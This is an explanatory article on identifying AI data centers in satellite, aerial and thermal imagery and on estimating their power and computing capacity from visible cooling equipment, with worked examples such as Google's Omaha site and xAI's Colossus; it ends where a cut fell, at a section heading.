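# How satellite, aerial and thermal imagery reveals large AI data centers

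## What an AI data center is and what satellites measure

An AI data center is a building, or a group of nearby buildings, that houses computers specialized for training and running artificial intelligence systems, and the equipment that powers and cools them. The largest have the electrical capacity of a mid-sized city. Operators publish only some facts about their sites, so outside analysts use satellite images to estimate part of what is missing. Epoch AI, a research organization that keeps a public database of the largest sites, estimates their power, computing capacity and cost from high-resolution images, permits and knowledge of how data centers are built. Images are informative because most of the power and cooling equipment is outdoors, even though the computers are inside.

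### How electricity enters and heat leaves

The computing takes place on accelerators, chips that perform many simple multiplications at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, but Google and Amazon also design their own, the TPU and Trainium respectively. Training a large model spreads one calculation over tens of thousands of chips, which constantly exchange intermediate results. Builders therefore pack the chips tightly, with short, fast links inside each rack and network switches between racks. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes one standard product, Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, as a rack a little over two meters tall, with a cross-section of about half a square meter, that holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts (kW). A rack in a data center without AI hardware commonly draws about 10 kW.

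Electricity usually arrives from the grid through a substation, which steps down the voltage. Some operators also install gas turbines, often because they want to start before the grid connection is ready. Stargate Abilene in Texas, which Oracle owns and OpenAI uses, was to start on its own gas turbines and add grid power later. Backup generators, typically diesel, take over if the main supply fails.

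Almost all of the electricity a data center uses becomes heat. Current warms a chip's circuits as they switch, and the chip neither stores the energy nor turns it into motion. The signals that leave through optical fiber carry away a negligible amount of energy. Switches, power supplies and pumps also turn nearly all of their electricity into heat, so a site that draws 500 megawatts (MW) must continuously shed nearly 500 MW of heat.

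At more than 100 kW per rack, fans and air conditioning no longer suffice. Liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to water, which carries it out of the hall. Designers then have two common choices:

- A water-cooled chiller, which works like a refrigerator, moves the heat into a second water loop that ends in a cooling tower. There, large fans draw air past the water and some of it evaporates, taking heat with it.
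- An air-cooled chiller does without the second loop. Many small fans pull outside air across its refrigerant coils, which saves water but tends to cost more electricity.

Either way, the last machine in the chain needs open air, so it normally stands beside the building or on its roof. One exception is Amazon's standard design, which has no obvious external fans, although Epoch AI expects it to become less viable as racks draw more power.

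### Measuring a site's size

IT power is the electrical power that the computing equipment alone uses, and analysts quote it as a capacity in megawatts or gigawatts (GW). Peak power usage effectiveness (peak PUE) is the power capacity of the whole facility divided by its IT power capacity. The ordinary PUE that companies report is the same ratio for energy used over a period. It tends to be lower because cooling uses the most power on hot days; Google's averaged 1.09 in 2025. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets a default peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers (companies such as Google and Amazon that run very large computing services) and 1.4 for everyone else.

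Computing capacity needs a separate unit from power because newer chips do more work per watt. A site's capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e) is the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs that would match its peak performance. Epoch AI calculates this by dividing the total 8-bit operations per second that the site's chips can perform by 1.979 × 10¹⁵, the rating of one H100.

Suppose a site holds 100,000 chips, each of which draws 1 kW and performs 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. The chips alone need 100 MW. From Nvidia's specifications and reference designs, Epoch AI derives a factor of 1.53 for the rest of each server and another of 1.14 for switches and other shared equipment. With a peak PUE of 1.4, the sums are:

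- IT power = 100 MW × 1.53 × 1.14 ≈ 174 MW
- Facility power = 174 MW × 1.4 ≈ 244 MW
- Computing capacity = 100,000 × (5 × 10¹⁵) / (1.979 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 253,000 H100e

Only about 41 percent of the facility's power reaches the chips. If a hyperscaler ran the same hardware at a peak PUE of 1.2, facility power would fall to 209 MW with no change in computing capacity. A figure in megawatts is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it refers to IT power or to the whole facility.

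At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI's database covered 99 sites with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power. For comparison, New York City's peak demand is 11 GW. The table below lists the five largest sites by IT power, with the last column calculated by division.

| Site | Owner | IT power (MW) | Computing capacity (H100e) | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
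| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |

(Older sources call SpaceXAI by its former name, xAI.) New Carlisle has a quarter more power than Abilene but a fifth less computing capacity, probably because Amazon fills its sites with Trainium chips, while most of the others rely on Nvidia. Analysts can estimate a site's power from its outdoor equipment, but to get from power to computing capacity they have to know, or guess, which chips are inside.

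All these figures are capacities. Average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. The figures also go out of date quickly. Only days earlier, Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 946 MW and ranked it second. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI finds that computing capacity doubles every seven months, and the difference is consistent with chips becoming steadily more efficient. Chinese sites for which estimates exist are much smaller. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

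Epoch AI estimates that in early November the database covered 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 78 percent. The rest probably includes many sites under 100 MW, which get less news coverage and take up less land.

### What each kind of sensor records

A satellite's usefulness for this work depends mostly on its resolution (the width of ground covered by one pixel) and its revisit time (the interval between usable images of the same place). A camera that resolves small objects generally images a narrow strip of ground, so it cannot cover every place often.

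Optical sensors record reflected sunlight in visible and near-infrared wavelengths, and their images look like photographs from above. They need daylight and a clear sky. The main free source is Sentinel-2, which the European Space Agency (ESA) operates. *Statut et Perspectives de la Mission Sentinel-2* (Gascon, 2025) gives its finest resolution as 10 m and its revisit time as five days at the equator with two satellites. Clear images are less frequent because of clouds. The mission aims for one cloud-free product every 15 to 30 days over Europe and Africa, according to eoPortal, a directory of Earth observation missions. An older third satellite will provide some extra images until 31 December 2026, according to ESA's *Sentinel-2A Extension Campaign*.

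In a 10 m image, a data hall 300 m long and 100 m wide fills 300 pixels, enough to show the hall and roughly when its roof went on. A cooling-tower fan 5.5 m across, the size Epoch AI reports at a Google building in Omaha, is smaller than one pixel. Commercial satellites from firms such as Airbus and Vantor take images at 30 to 50 cm resolution, in which the same fan is 11 to 18 pixels across. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* sets 50 cm as the threshold for identifying most of a site's outdoor equipment, though the small fans on air-cooled chillers generally require images finer than 30 cm. Analysts can buy such images from an archive or pay a vendor to point a satellite at a chosen place. Google Earth shows many for free, but without a choice of date.

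Thermal sensors record the infrared radiation that surfaces emit, by day or night, and so indicate surface temperature. Clouds block this radiation too. The American Landsat satellites provide free thermal images with pixels about 100 m wide, so the hall just described covers about three of them. In March 2026, The National's *Heat-tracking satellite can see inside conflict zone buildings* (2026) showed a new Landsat image of a Qatari refinery beside an older, sharper one from SatVu, a British company. SatVu's HotSat-2, which went into orbit on 30 March 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 m. The company describes its cameras as 30 times more powerful than Landsat's. This presumably refers to detail, not to sensitivity to small temperature differences, because Landsat's pixels are about 30 times as wide.

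HotSat-2 is now in service. In May, SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) presented the satellite's first images, which show two refineries and a gas liquefaction plant. SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026) reported that commercial service began on 29 June, and the World Meteorological Organization's database entry *Satellite* listed it as operational on 1 July. But one satellite cannot watch many places closely, and SatVu's larger fleet is still only planned.

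Radar satellites send out their own pulses and record the echoes, which depend on the shape, roughness and material of what the pulses hit. They work at night and through cloud, which makes them valuable where optical images are scarce. ESA's Sentinel-1 is the main free source. *Sentinel-1 Mission Status* (Miranda, Pinheiro and colleagues, 2026) gives a repeat cycle of 12 days for each satellite and six for the pair. According to *Sentinel-1 orbital reconfiguration dates*, ESA scheduled the oldest satellite to retire on 29 June 2026, leaving the two newest, Sentinel-1C and 1D.

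Another class of instrument measures gases in the air rather than imaging the site. NASA's TEMPO, in geostationary orbit above North America, splits reflected sunlight into its wavelengths. Nitrogen dioxide, which engines and turbines emit when they burn fuel, absorbs some of those wavelengths more than others. Analysts use the absorption to calculate how much gas lay along the light's slanted path, then divide by a geometric correction, the air mass factor, to get the amount in a vertical column. *A New Era of Air Quality Monitoring from Space over North America* (Liu, 2026) describes TEMPO as the first space instrument to provide such measurements hourly over the continent, though only in daytime; GEMS covers Asia and Sentinel-4 covers Europe. NASA ARSET's *NASA Satellite Observations and Tools for Air Quality Management* (2026) lists TEMPO's pixel size as 2.0 by 4.75 km. A data center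 that runs on grid power emits no nitrogen dioxide on site for TEMPO to measure, except when its backup generators run.

TEMPO's future is less certain than that of the others. A 2026 status report published by CEOS, the international Committee on Earth Observation Satellites, described the instrument as healthy. According to the report, its first mission extension ends in September 2026, and any continuation depends on NASA's reviews.

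| Instrument | Resolution | Revisit time | Cost or access | Smallest relevant object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2, optical | 10 m | 5 days, longer with cloud | Free | Cleared plot or data hall |
| Commercial optical | About 30–50 cm | On order, if the sky is clear | About $15 to several hundred dollars per km² | Generator or cooling-tower fan |
| Landsat, thermal | About 100 m | 8 days with two satellites | Free | Large data hall, as a few pixels |
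| HotSat-2, thermal | Up to 3.5 m | On order, one satellite | Paid; barred to countries under UK trade embargo | Large generator or row of chillers (expected) |
| Sentinel-1, radar | About 5 by 20 m | 6 days with two satellites | Free | Large building or steel frame |
| TEMPO, gases | 2.0 by 4.75 km | Hourly in daylight | Free | Exhaust from a large power plant |

A single recent high-resolution image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars, more than the price per square kilometer suggests. Analysts therefore usually scan wide areas in free, coarse images and buy high-resolution ones for places they already suspect. Aircraft and drones can carry optical and thermal cameras much closer, where the law and local authorities allow it.

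### Who looks, and what they want to know

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) names the public, researchers, policymakers and investors as its intended users. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, sells companies a data center model that also draws on satellite images. Governments want to plan electricity supply and follow the progress of rival states, and AI companies can monitor competitors. In Memphis, residents had an interest in whether xAI was running more gas turbines than its permits allowed. People who design international agreements to limit AI development want to detect sites that break the terms, which is a more demanding use. The International Atomic Energy Agency offers a precedent, since it employs a team of satellite image analysts to help verify nuclear safeguards.

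These users have different questions. The residents of Memphis knew exactly where to look, while an inspector working under an agreement might begin with a map of an entire country. Their questions can be separated into four: is something there, is it a data center, how large is it, and is it running?

Sentinel-2 images can reveal possible construction sites over very large areas by showing changes, such as bare earth where there used to be fields. A warehouse site looks the same at this stage, so identifying a data center requires images sharp enough to show its cooling units, generators and substation. Analysts can count and measure that equipment to estimate the data center's capacity, but not how much of that capacity is in use. A finished hall can look the same in an optical image whether its computers are idle or fully loaded, so evidence that it is running has to come mainly from heat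 or exhaust.

Specialists disagree about how much images can reveal about a data center. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that the number, type and power consumption of the chips are all difficult to determine from images. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that optical images cannot show the chips, but defends their use for checking construction and making broad estimates of capacity. It considers them poorly suited to finding unknown data centers from scratch or following daily operation. Neither claims that an image can identify who is renting the computers. Epoch AI sometimes cannot establish this even for a site whose capacity it has estimated well.

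## Recognizing a data center in a high-resolution image

An analyst with a sharp image of a suspected site usually starts at the largest building and works outward. A data hall is essentially a big box with a flat roof, so it is hard to identify by itself. The equipment around it is more distinctive because operators have only a few common ways to power, back up and cool their computers.

The key below combines descriptions by the Federation of American Scientists and Epoch AI with some familiar look-alikes from other industries. Most of the descriptions come from American sites, and they are only guidelines because equipment varies between companies and countries.

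| Feature | Appearance from above | Resolution needed | Look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data hall | Largest building on the site, with a flat or gently sloping roof, often white | 10 m for the outline, 50 cm for the surroundings | Warehouse, factory, cold store |
| Cooling tower | Block with one or more large circular fans, usually in a row or cluster | 50 cm | Air-cooled condenser; cooling tower of a factory or hospital |
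| Air-cooled chiller | Long box with a grid of small fans | Finer than 30 cm to make out the fans | Backup generator; ordinary rooftop air conditioner |
| Backup generator | Narrow, pale box without visible fans, in an evenly spaced row beside the hall | 50 cm | Shipping container; chiller in a blurred image |
| Substation | Gray lot with boxes, thin steel frames and their shadows | 50 cm | Switchyard; substation that serves a neighbor |
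| Power line | Line of evenly spaced towers, sometimes in a cleared strip | 50 cm for the towers, 10 m for a strip through forest | Line to another large electricity user |

### The hall and its cooling equipment

Data center operators favor pale roofs, which reflect sunlight, and flat roofs, which can carry cooling equipment, but many other large buildings have them too. The edges of the building are more informative. If they show only trucks and loading areas, the building is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A data center also tends to have a much smaller office building near its entrance or parking lot.

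An analyst tells cooling towers from air-cooled chillers mainly by the size and number of their fans. A chiller's fans are typically a little under a meter across. In a 50 cm image, each fan is less than two pixels wide and blurs into its neighbors, so the whole chiller can look like a generator. At 30 cm, each fan is about three pixels wide, and the grid of fans starts to become visible. In a close-up of Stargate Abilene, Epoch AI counted 24 fans on each unit in a row and concluded that the units were air-cooled chillers. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, so the cooling tower is the only part of that system visible from above.

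Large fans do not always indicate a cooling tower. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook a set of air-cooled condensers, which also have fans but do not evaporate water, for cooling towers. Its capacity model therefore produced an estimate of 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Video and thermal images from drones sometimes help Epoch AI determine which type of equipment a site uses.

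### Generators, substations and power lines

Backup generators are easiest to recognize by their arrangement. A single generator looks much like a shipping container, but operators typically install many identical units at regular intervals along the side of a hall. Exhaust stacks may stick up from them. Some sites use gas turbines as their main power source, and these are larger and have round stacks.

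A substation contains box-shaped transformers, steel frames that hold up equipment, and metal bars that carry current between its parts. The steel is thin, so its shadow on the concrete can be easier to see than the steel itself. A switchyard looks similar but reroutes power without changing the voltage, so it generally has no transformers. Cables between the substation and the data hall may run underground, so an analyst who sees no connection cannot rule one out. The Federation of American Scientists also warns that a substation next door may belong to an unrelated plant.

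High-voltage lines are better evidence of how much power a site uses than of what kind of site it is. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with notes on enforcement, points out that even public satellite images show the lines to aluminum smelters and desalination plants, which need amounts of power comparable to those of large data centers. It describes it as unlikely that any large data center currently relies on buried transmission lines.

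### Why Epoch AI looks for a combination

Epoch AI distinguishes AI data centers from warehouses and factories by looking for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation together. The cooling equipment indicates that the building produces a lot of heat, the generators that a power interruption would be costly, and the substation that the site draws far more power than an ordinary business. Many buildings need one of these, but few need all three on such a scale.

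Cooling is the most useful of the three, partly because it also helps estimate power. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain said the organization focuses on cooling for this reason. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) also calls cooling the key feature that separates data centers from other buildings. Yet it reports that 43 percent of American commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones.

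These percentages give a rough estimate of how strongly a cooling tower indicates a data center. If every data center had one, a tower on a large building would multiply the odds that the building is a data center by 1/0.43, or about 2.3. Odds of 1 to 100 would rise only to about 1 to 43. On a smaller building, the factor would be 1/0.03, or about 33. The true factors are lower because many data centers use air-cooled chillers instead.

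Generators and a substation further raise the odds that a building is a data center, but not as much as they would if the features occurred independently. A hospital, for instance, often has both cooling towers and backup generators because it needs reliable power and air conditioning. The quantity of equipment also matters, since a hospital generally has a handful of generators, while a large data center may have dozens.

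### Colossus 1 in Memphis

The Federation of American Scientists applied this approach to xAI's Colossus 1, using an image from 19 October 2025. The main building is in the middle of the site and has a flat white roof and a much larger footprint than anything around it. But the Federation's analyst says the building might not be recognizable as a data center without the equipment nearby, which makes sense because xAI set up Colossus in a former appliance factory.

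Three substations stand to the northeast, northwest and southeast, each a rectangular gray lot with thin steel frames. In July 2024 the local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, published its own annotated satellite picture, which marked the first two and gave their capacities. The analyst inferred the third substation's capacity from the fact that it is similar in size to the northwestern one, and a later statement by the utility was broadly consistent with that estimate.

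The site has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, a mix the analyst calls unique. The towers are the larger blocks, and the chillers stand in neat rows. The backup generators are long, pale boxes without fans, and gas turbines stand in separate groups.

A parking lot lies west of the hall, and an unpaved area with white containers lies south of the lot. The analyst concluded that the containers, which could be mistaken for generators by shape alone, were probably there for storage or construction, because the ground is open and other movable objects stand around them. Work on the site evidently continued after the computers had started running.

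This demonstration used a famous site, and the analyst already knew what the building was and had contributed to Epoch AI's annotations of the same image, so it doesn't test whether anyone could have found the site. It does show how much the identification depends on layout and how useful a utility's map can be for checking it.

### Amazon's buildings in Madison County

Epoch AI learned from The New York Times that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi, and further reading placed some of them in Madison County. The researchers had no address, so they looked over a large part of the county in Google Earth and noticed a wide area of freshly cleared land. When they zoomed in, they saw buildings that could be data centers. Their design matched that of an Amazon data center the researchers had already identified in Indiana.

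The comparison worked because Amazon reuses its designs. A known building by the same company can be a better guide than a general list of features, particularly for Amazon, whose standard buildings lack obvious fans. Such a comparison is less useful for a company's first site or for a data center in a converted building. The researchers also knew the owner and the county from the start. Without that information, cleared land and large new buildings would have been much weaker evidence.

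Data centers also tend to cluster, so finding one can lead to another. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus site in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, Epoch AI came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites. When a search of existing images fails, Epoch AI's researchers use AI tools to look for permits and other documents that may contain an exact address.

### Buildings that look similar

Ordinary warehouses are fairly easy to exclude once they are finished, because they have loading docks but little cooling equipment and no large substation. Cold stores are harder to exclude because they are also large, pale boxes and may have refrigeration condensers with fans on the roof. But a cold store normally has a long row of docks with trailers for moving food in and out, and it needs much less cooling for its floor area than an AI data center.

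Some factories have all three of the features that Epoch AI looks for. A semiconductor plant, for example, needs constant cooling and a reliable supply of electricity. An analyst can look for signs of production, such as gas tanks, pipes between buildings, regular deliveries and parking for a large workforce. Aluminum smelters and desalination plants have similar power lines but are easier to tell apart from data centers in sharp images, because smelters have very long parallel halls and desalination plants need pipes to bring in seawater. These distinctions are based on general knowledge of the industries, not on measured error rates. The Federation of American Scientists still considers distinguishing data centers from other industrial sites a challenge for automated recognition.

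A cryptocurrency mine resembles an AI data center even more closely, because it is also a building full of computers. The mine at Rockdale, Texas, has a capacity of about 700 MW, as much as some of the largest AI sites. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, a news report on a SatVu image, describes rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards there. Miners have less reason to buy backup generators, because they lose only the income from the period of an outage and can usually tolerate that.

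A lack of generators is therefore an unreliable hint that a site is a cryptocurrency mine. Epoch AI finds that AI data centers sometimes have far less backup capacity than their peak power, and that this is becoming more common at the largest sites. When generators are missing, ownership records are likely to be more reliable than the visible equipment for identifying the site.

Ordinary cloud data centers, which run websites, business software and storage, are the hardest facilities to distinguish from AI data centers. They use the same types of chillers, generators and substations, and often have the same operators.

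### Designs that break the pattern

In China, the substation is often inside a rectangular building, and Epoch AI looks for the cables coming out of the building. Operators in hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates may also put substations indoors to control the temperature. The Federation of American Scientists lists other possible reasons for housing a substation indoors, including the use of gas-insulated equipment and containing transformer noise. An analyst looking for an open gray lot could easily miss an indoor substation.

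Amazon's standard design is more difficult to recognize because its cooling equipment, the feature analysts rely on most, is hard to see from above. Such a building can still hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, according to Epoch AI. Halls can also vary in shape. Meta's Prometheus combines conventional buildings with rented data centers and weatherproof tents, 404 Media reported. Small data centers may occupy part of an existing commercial or industrial building and show few of the usual signs.

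A complete set of features in the expected arrangement is therefore fairly strong evidence of a data center, but the absence of one feature is only weak evidence against it. Permits can help when an image shows only some of the features. In the United States, data centers normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may give the number of generators, the address, the owner and the building plans. But local governments differ in what they publish, and many other countries publish less.

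### What can be seen of fiber

A data center also needs optical fiber to reach its users and sometimes to exchange data with other sites. A map of these connections could suggest which data centers work together, but images show very little of the fiber network. Neither Epoch AI nor the Federation of American Scientists lists fiber among the features it uses to identify data centers, and there is little published evidence on recognizing fiber from above. The points that follow are based on ordinary construction practice.

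A fiber cable is usually one to three centimeters thick, a small fraction of a pixel even at 30 cm resolution. Crews either bury it or hang it from poles that may also carry other lines. The cable gives off almost no heat. Even a visible cable would not reveal how much data it carries, since that depends on the number of fibers inside and the equipment at each end. An operator can upgrade that equipment without doing any work along the route.

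Laying a cable leaves more visible signs. A trench leaves a line of bare soil or fresh asphalt that may remain visible for weeks or months, but a trench for a water pipe or power cable looks much the same. Crews who drill horizontally disturb the ground only at the ends of each section. Long routes also need amplifiers, typically every 80 to 100 km, in small fenced huts that resemble the equipment shelters of phone masts or pipelines. Many cables follow the rights of way of railways, roads and pipelines, which are strips of land where a company has permission to build. These strips are often easy to see, but they look the same with or without a cable.

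Documents are a better source. Permits to dig in a road or cross a railway can show who laid a cable and where, and some carriers publish maps of their routes. Public databases list the networks present at some data centers. These records are incomplete, especially for private links between two sites of the same company, and rarely show what the traffic is for.

### Whether an image can show AI use

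An AI data center differs from others in its chips, which aren't visible in an image of the finished building, so analysts have to infer them. One clue is the amount of power and cooling equipment relative to floor area, since racks of AI chips draw much more power than ordinary racks.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss this clue but doubt that it would catch a government that wanted to hide something. Some of the newest chips require liquid cooling, but others, including some H100s, can use air cooling, and Scher and Thiergart expect that a state could disguise the remaining difference fairly easily. Operators of commercial sites seldom have a reason to disguise it, so the clue is more useful there. It is still not conclusive, because cryptocurrency mines are also dense and many cloud data centers contain a mixture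 of hardware.

A large data center is also not necessarily an AI data center. Scher and Thiergart cited an estimate that AI accounted for less than 20 percent of data center power use in 2024, so most of the data centers that a search by size would have found at the time had no AI chips. AI's share has probably grown since then.

A data center's owner and opening date are often better evidence of which chips it contains than the image is. Epoch AI uses sales data to estimate which chips each company owned at a given time, and assumes that chips go into service about three months after they are sold. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, a reasonable guess by this method would be a mixture of two recent types of TPU.

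It is even harder to tell whether a data center is training models or serving users. The same chips can do either job, and an operator can switch between the two in software without changing anything outdoors. Size offers a slight hint, because a large training run benefits from having many chips close together, whereas a company can serve users from many smaller sites. But large sites serve users too, and Scher and Thiergart note that Google trained its Gemini models across several data centers.

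Who uses a data center can also remain uncertain. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gave detailed estimates of the site's power, cost and four types of TPU, but marked Google DeepMind's use of the site as speculative.

The Federation of American Scientists largely shares Pilz and Heim's doubts about identifying the type of chips. It is slightly more hopeful about counting them, because images taken during construction might reveal how many rows of racks a hall will have. But an analyst would still need to know what goes into each rack.

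The main disagreement is about power. The Federation of American Scientists defends estimates from visible equipment, citing a range of roughly 200 to 500 MW for Colossus, against a published figure of 300 MW. That range is good enough to tell a very large site from a medium-sized one, which matters for planning the electricity supply, but it is too wide for a precise chip count. It also covers what the site could draw, not what it does draw. Pilz and Heim set a more demanding task, so both positions are defensible.

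*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggested that sub-meter satellite or aerial images could reveal specialized cooling units and even the movement of computing equipment. Epoch AI's work supports the claim about cooling units at many sites. The claim about movement is less convincing, since a truck full of servers looks like any other truck.

Scher and Thiergart, citing Pilz and Heim, thought that satellite images were unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers, and that AI data centers were liable to be mistaken for industrial buildings. More recently, Koopmanschap and Barten wrote that satellite surveillance reliably detects facilities above about 10 MW. That seems too optimistic for recognition from images alone, since even in Madison County, where the buildings were large and new, the researchers knew the owner's name before they began.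 *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) more modestly proposes combining satellite or aerial images with inspections of suspect sites. Inspectors who can open the racks can identify the chips directly instead of inferring them from the cooling equipment.

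## Estimating power and computing capacity from visible equipment

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center leaves it as heat, so the operator has to install enough cooling for the computers' full load. An analyst can therefore roughly estimate a data center's power from its cooling equipment, and then estimate how many chips that power could supply. Epoch AI uses this method when it has no better evidence, such as a confirmed chip count.

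### From fans to megawatts

The analyst first identifies the type of cooling equipment, because Epoch AI uses separate models for cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. The analyst then counts the units and the fans on each, and measures either the fans' diameter or each unit's footprint.

To turn these measurements into megawatts, Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a regression to them. This is a statistical formula that, for a unit of a given type and size, predicts the capacity a manufacturer would typically state. Two further formulas lead from cooling to power:

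- IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
- Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling equipment must remove along with the heat from the IT equipment. This total is somewhat more than the IT power but less than the power of the whole facility, so the overhead lies between 1 and the peak PUE.

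The default peak PUE values of 1.2 and 1.4 are informed guesses. Among other evidence, Epoch AI cites the Uptime Institute, an industry body, which reports an average PUE of 1.44 for data centers of at least 30 MW. Choosing 1.2 or 1.4 changes the estimate of facility power but hardly affects the estimate of IT power.

Small measurement errors can noticeably change a capacity estimate. If a cooling tower's capacity rises with the area of its fans, overestimating the diameter of a 5.5 m fan by one pixel inflates the estimate by about 11 percent in an image with 30 cm pixels and 19 percent in one with 50 cm pixels. Missing one of seven equal towers lowers the estimate by 14 percent.

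### A Google building in Omaha

Epoch AI demonstrates the method on a building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska. A high-resolution image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across. The model uses these figures to estimate a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower.

The model's result can be checked against a permit document, which lists the towers' water capacity as 144,480 gallons per minute. The industry usually counts 3 gallons per minute as one cooling tower ton, or 4,396 watts of heat. The permitted capacity is therefore 48,160 tons, or about 212 MW, which is less than 1 percent above the model's result.

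This match shows that the model can reproduce the nominal rating of a set of towers from the size of their fans, but it doesn't show how much heat the building produces. The heat that water carries away depends on both how fast it flows and how much it cools, and the standard conversion assumes a drop of 10°F (5.6°C). If the water cooled by 8°C, the same flow would remove 305 MW.

Estimating the building's IT power requires a value for the cooling overhead. An overhead of 1.1, the midpoint between 1 and Google's default peak PUE of 1.2, would give 210.5 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 191 MW. Overheads of 1.2 and 1 would give 175 and 211 MW, respectively.

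Yet Epoch AI lists only 79 MW of IT power for each of the three buildings now operating in Omaha, and its page for the site does not explain the difference. At about 30 MW per tower, three of the seven towers would be roughly enough for 79 MW. Google may have installed spare towers to allow for maintenance, or sized the cooling for denser hardware that it plans to add later. The estimate of cooling capacity is nearly perfect, but converting it to IT power with reasonable assumptions gives 2.4 times Epoch AI's figure.

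### From megawatts to chips

Sometimes a company reveals how many chips a site has. Epoch AI then works in the opposite direction, from chips to power, and considers the result more trustworthy than one from cooling:

- IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead

Server power per chip already includes each chip's share of the rest of its server, so the only further factor is the IT overhead, the 1.14 for shared equipment. When the number of chips is unknown, Epoch AI infers the likely type from the owner and the opening date, as the previous section described, and applies three formulas:

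- Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)
- Performance = number of chips × operations per second per chip
- H100e = performance ÷ (3.958 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 2)

The last formula divides by two because Nvidia's data sheets normally state the speed "with sparsity", a shortcut that works only if many of the numbers in a calculation are zero. Most training runs do not use it, so the relevant speed is half as high. Product names can introduce another factor of two. A GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 GPUs, so a report that a site has 50,000 GB200s could mean either 50,000 or 100,000 GPUs. Epoch AI finds that writers usually mean the number of GPUs.

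For Google's chips, Epoch AI uses a combined server and IT overhead of 1.74, taken from an Nvidia system. The table below applies this factor to the Omaha building, once with the IT power calculated from its cooling and once with Epoch AI's figure of 79 MW. Both calculations assume that the building contains only TPU v7 chips and that each chip draws 1 kW, which is a round-number guess. Google states that a TPU v7 performs about 4.6 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

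| Step | Starting from cooling | Starting from 79 MW |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 191 MW | 79 MW |
| Facility power, at a peak PUE of 1.2 | 230 MW | 95 MW |
| Number of chips | 110,000 | 45,000 |
| Computing capacity | 256,000 H100e | 106,000 H100e |

Epoch AI estimates 111,000 H100e for the newest Omaha building, which probably has a mix of TPUs. This is close to the figure in the second column, but partly by luck, because a different guess for chip power would have changed the result proportionally.

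Any error in estimated IT power carries over to every figure calculated from it, including cost. Epoch AI estimates cost at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $26 billion for servers and networks.

### How large the errors are

Epoch AI tested its cooling model against the true cooling capacity in two cases, and the estimates were nearly perfect. In other cases it had a different reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, and the model's results fell between 77 and 118 percent of that value. Epoch AI also states that an estimate of IT power will be within a factor of 1.4 of the actual value 80 percent of the time. For an estimate of 100 MW, the actual value would therefore lie between about 71 and 140 MW in four cases out of five.

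The range of 77 to 118 percent probably makes the model look better than it is. The largest error was initially higher, and Epoch AI then tuned the model, partly on the same reference data. The range therefore shows how well the model fits sites used to tune it, and errors at new sites are likely to be larger. Some of the reference values are themselves estimates. The two near-perfect results concern cooling capacity, so they don't test the step from cooling to IT power, where the problems in Omaha arise.

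A cooling unit's capacity also varies with operating conditions, which adds uncertainty. The same tower removes more heat when its fans turn faster, the air is drier or the incoming water is hotter. As the Federation of American Scientists points out, an analyst can count the towers but cannot determine their fan speed, so Epoch AI has to assume typical operating conditions. Product specifications suggest that the true capacity could be between half and twice the model's estimate, though Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice.

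Misidentifying cooling equipment can cause a large error in a power estimate. An estimate of 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater site was too high because it used a model for cooling towers on air-cooled condensers. Evaporating a liter of water absorbs about 2.4 megajoules of heat. Without evaporation, removing the same heat requires fans to move roughly 200 cubic meters of air, all of it warmed by 10°C. A fan of a given size therefore removes several times as much heat in a cooling tower as in a dry unit.

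An estimate that high was obviously wrong, but Epoch AI might have missed a smaller mistake. If an analyst misclassified only a third of a site's equipment, the result could be far too high and still look plausible. The error rates above therefore apply only if the equipment is classified correctly.

### Checking one estimate against others

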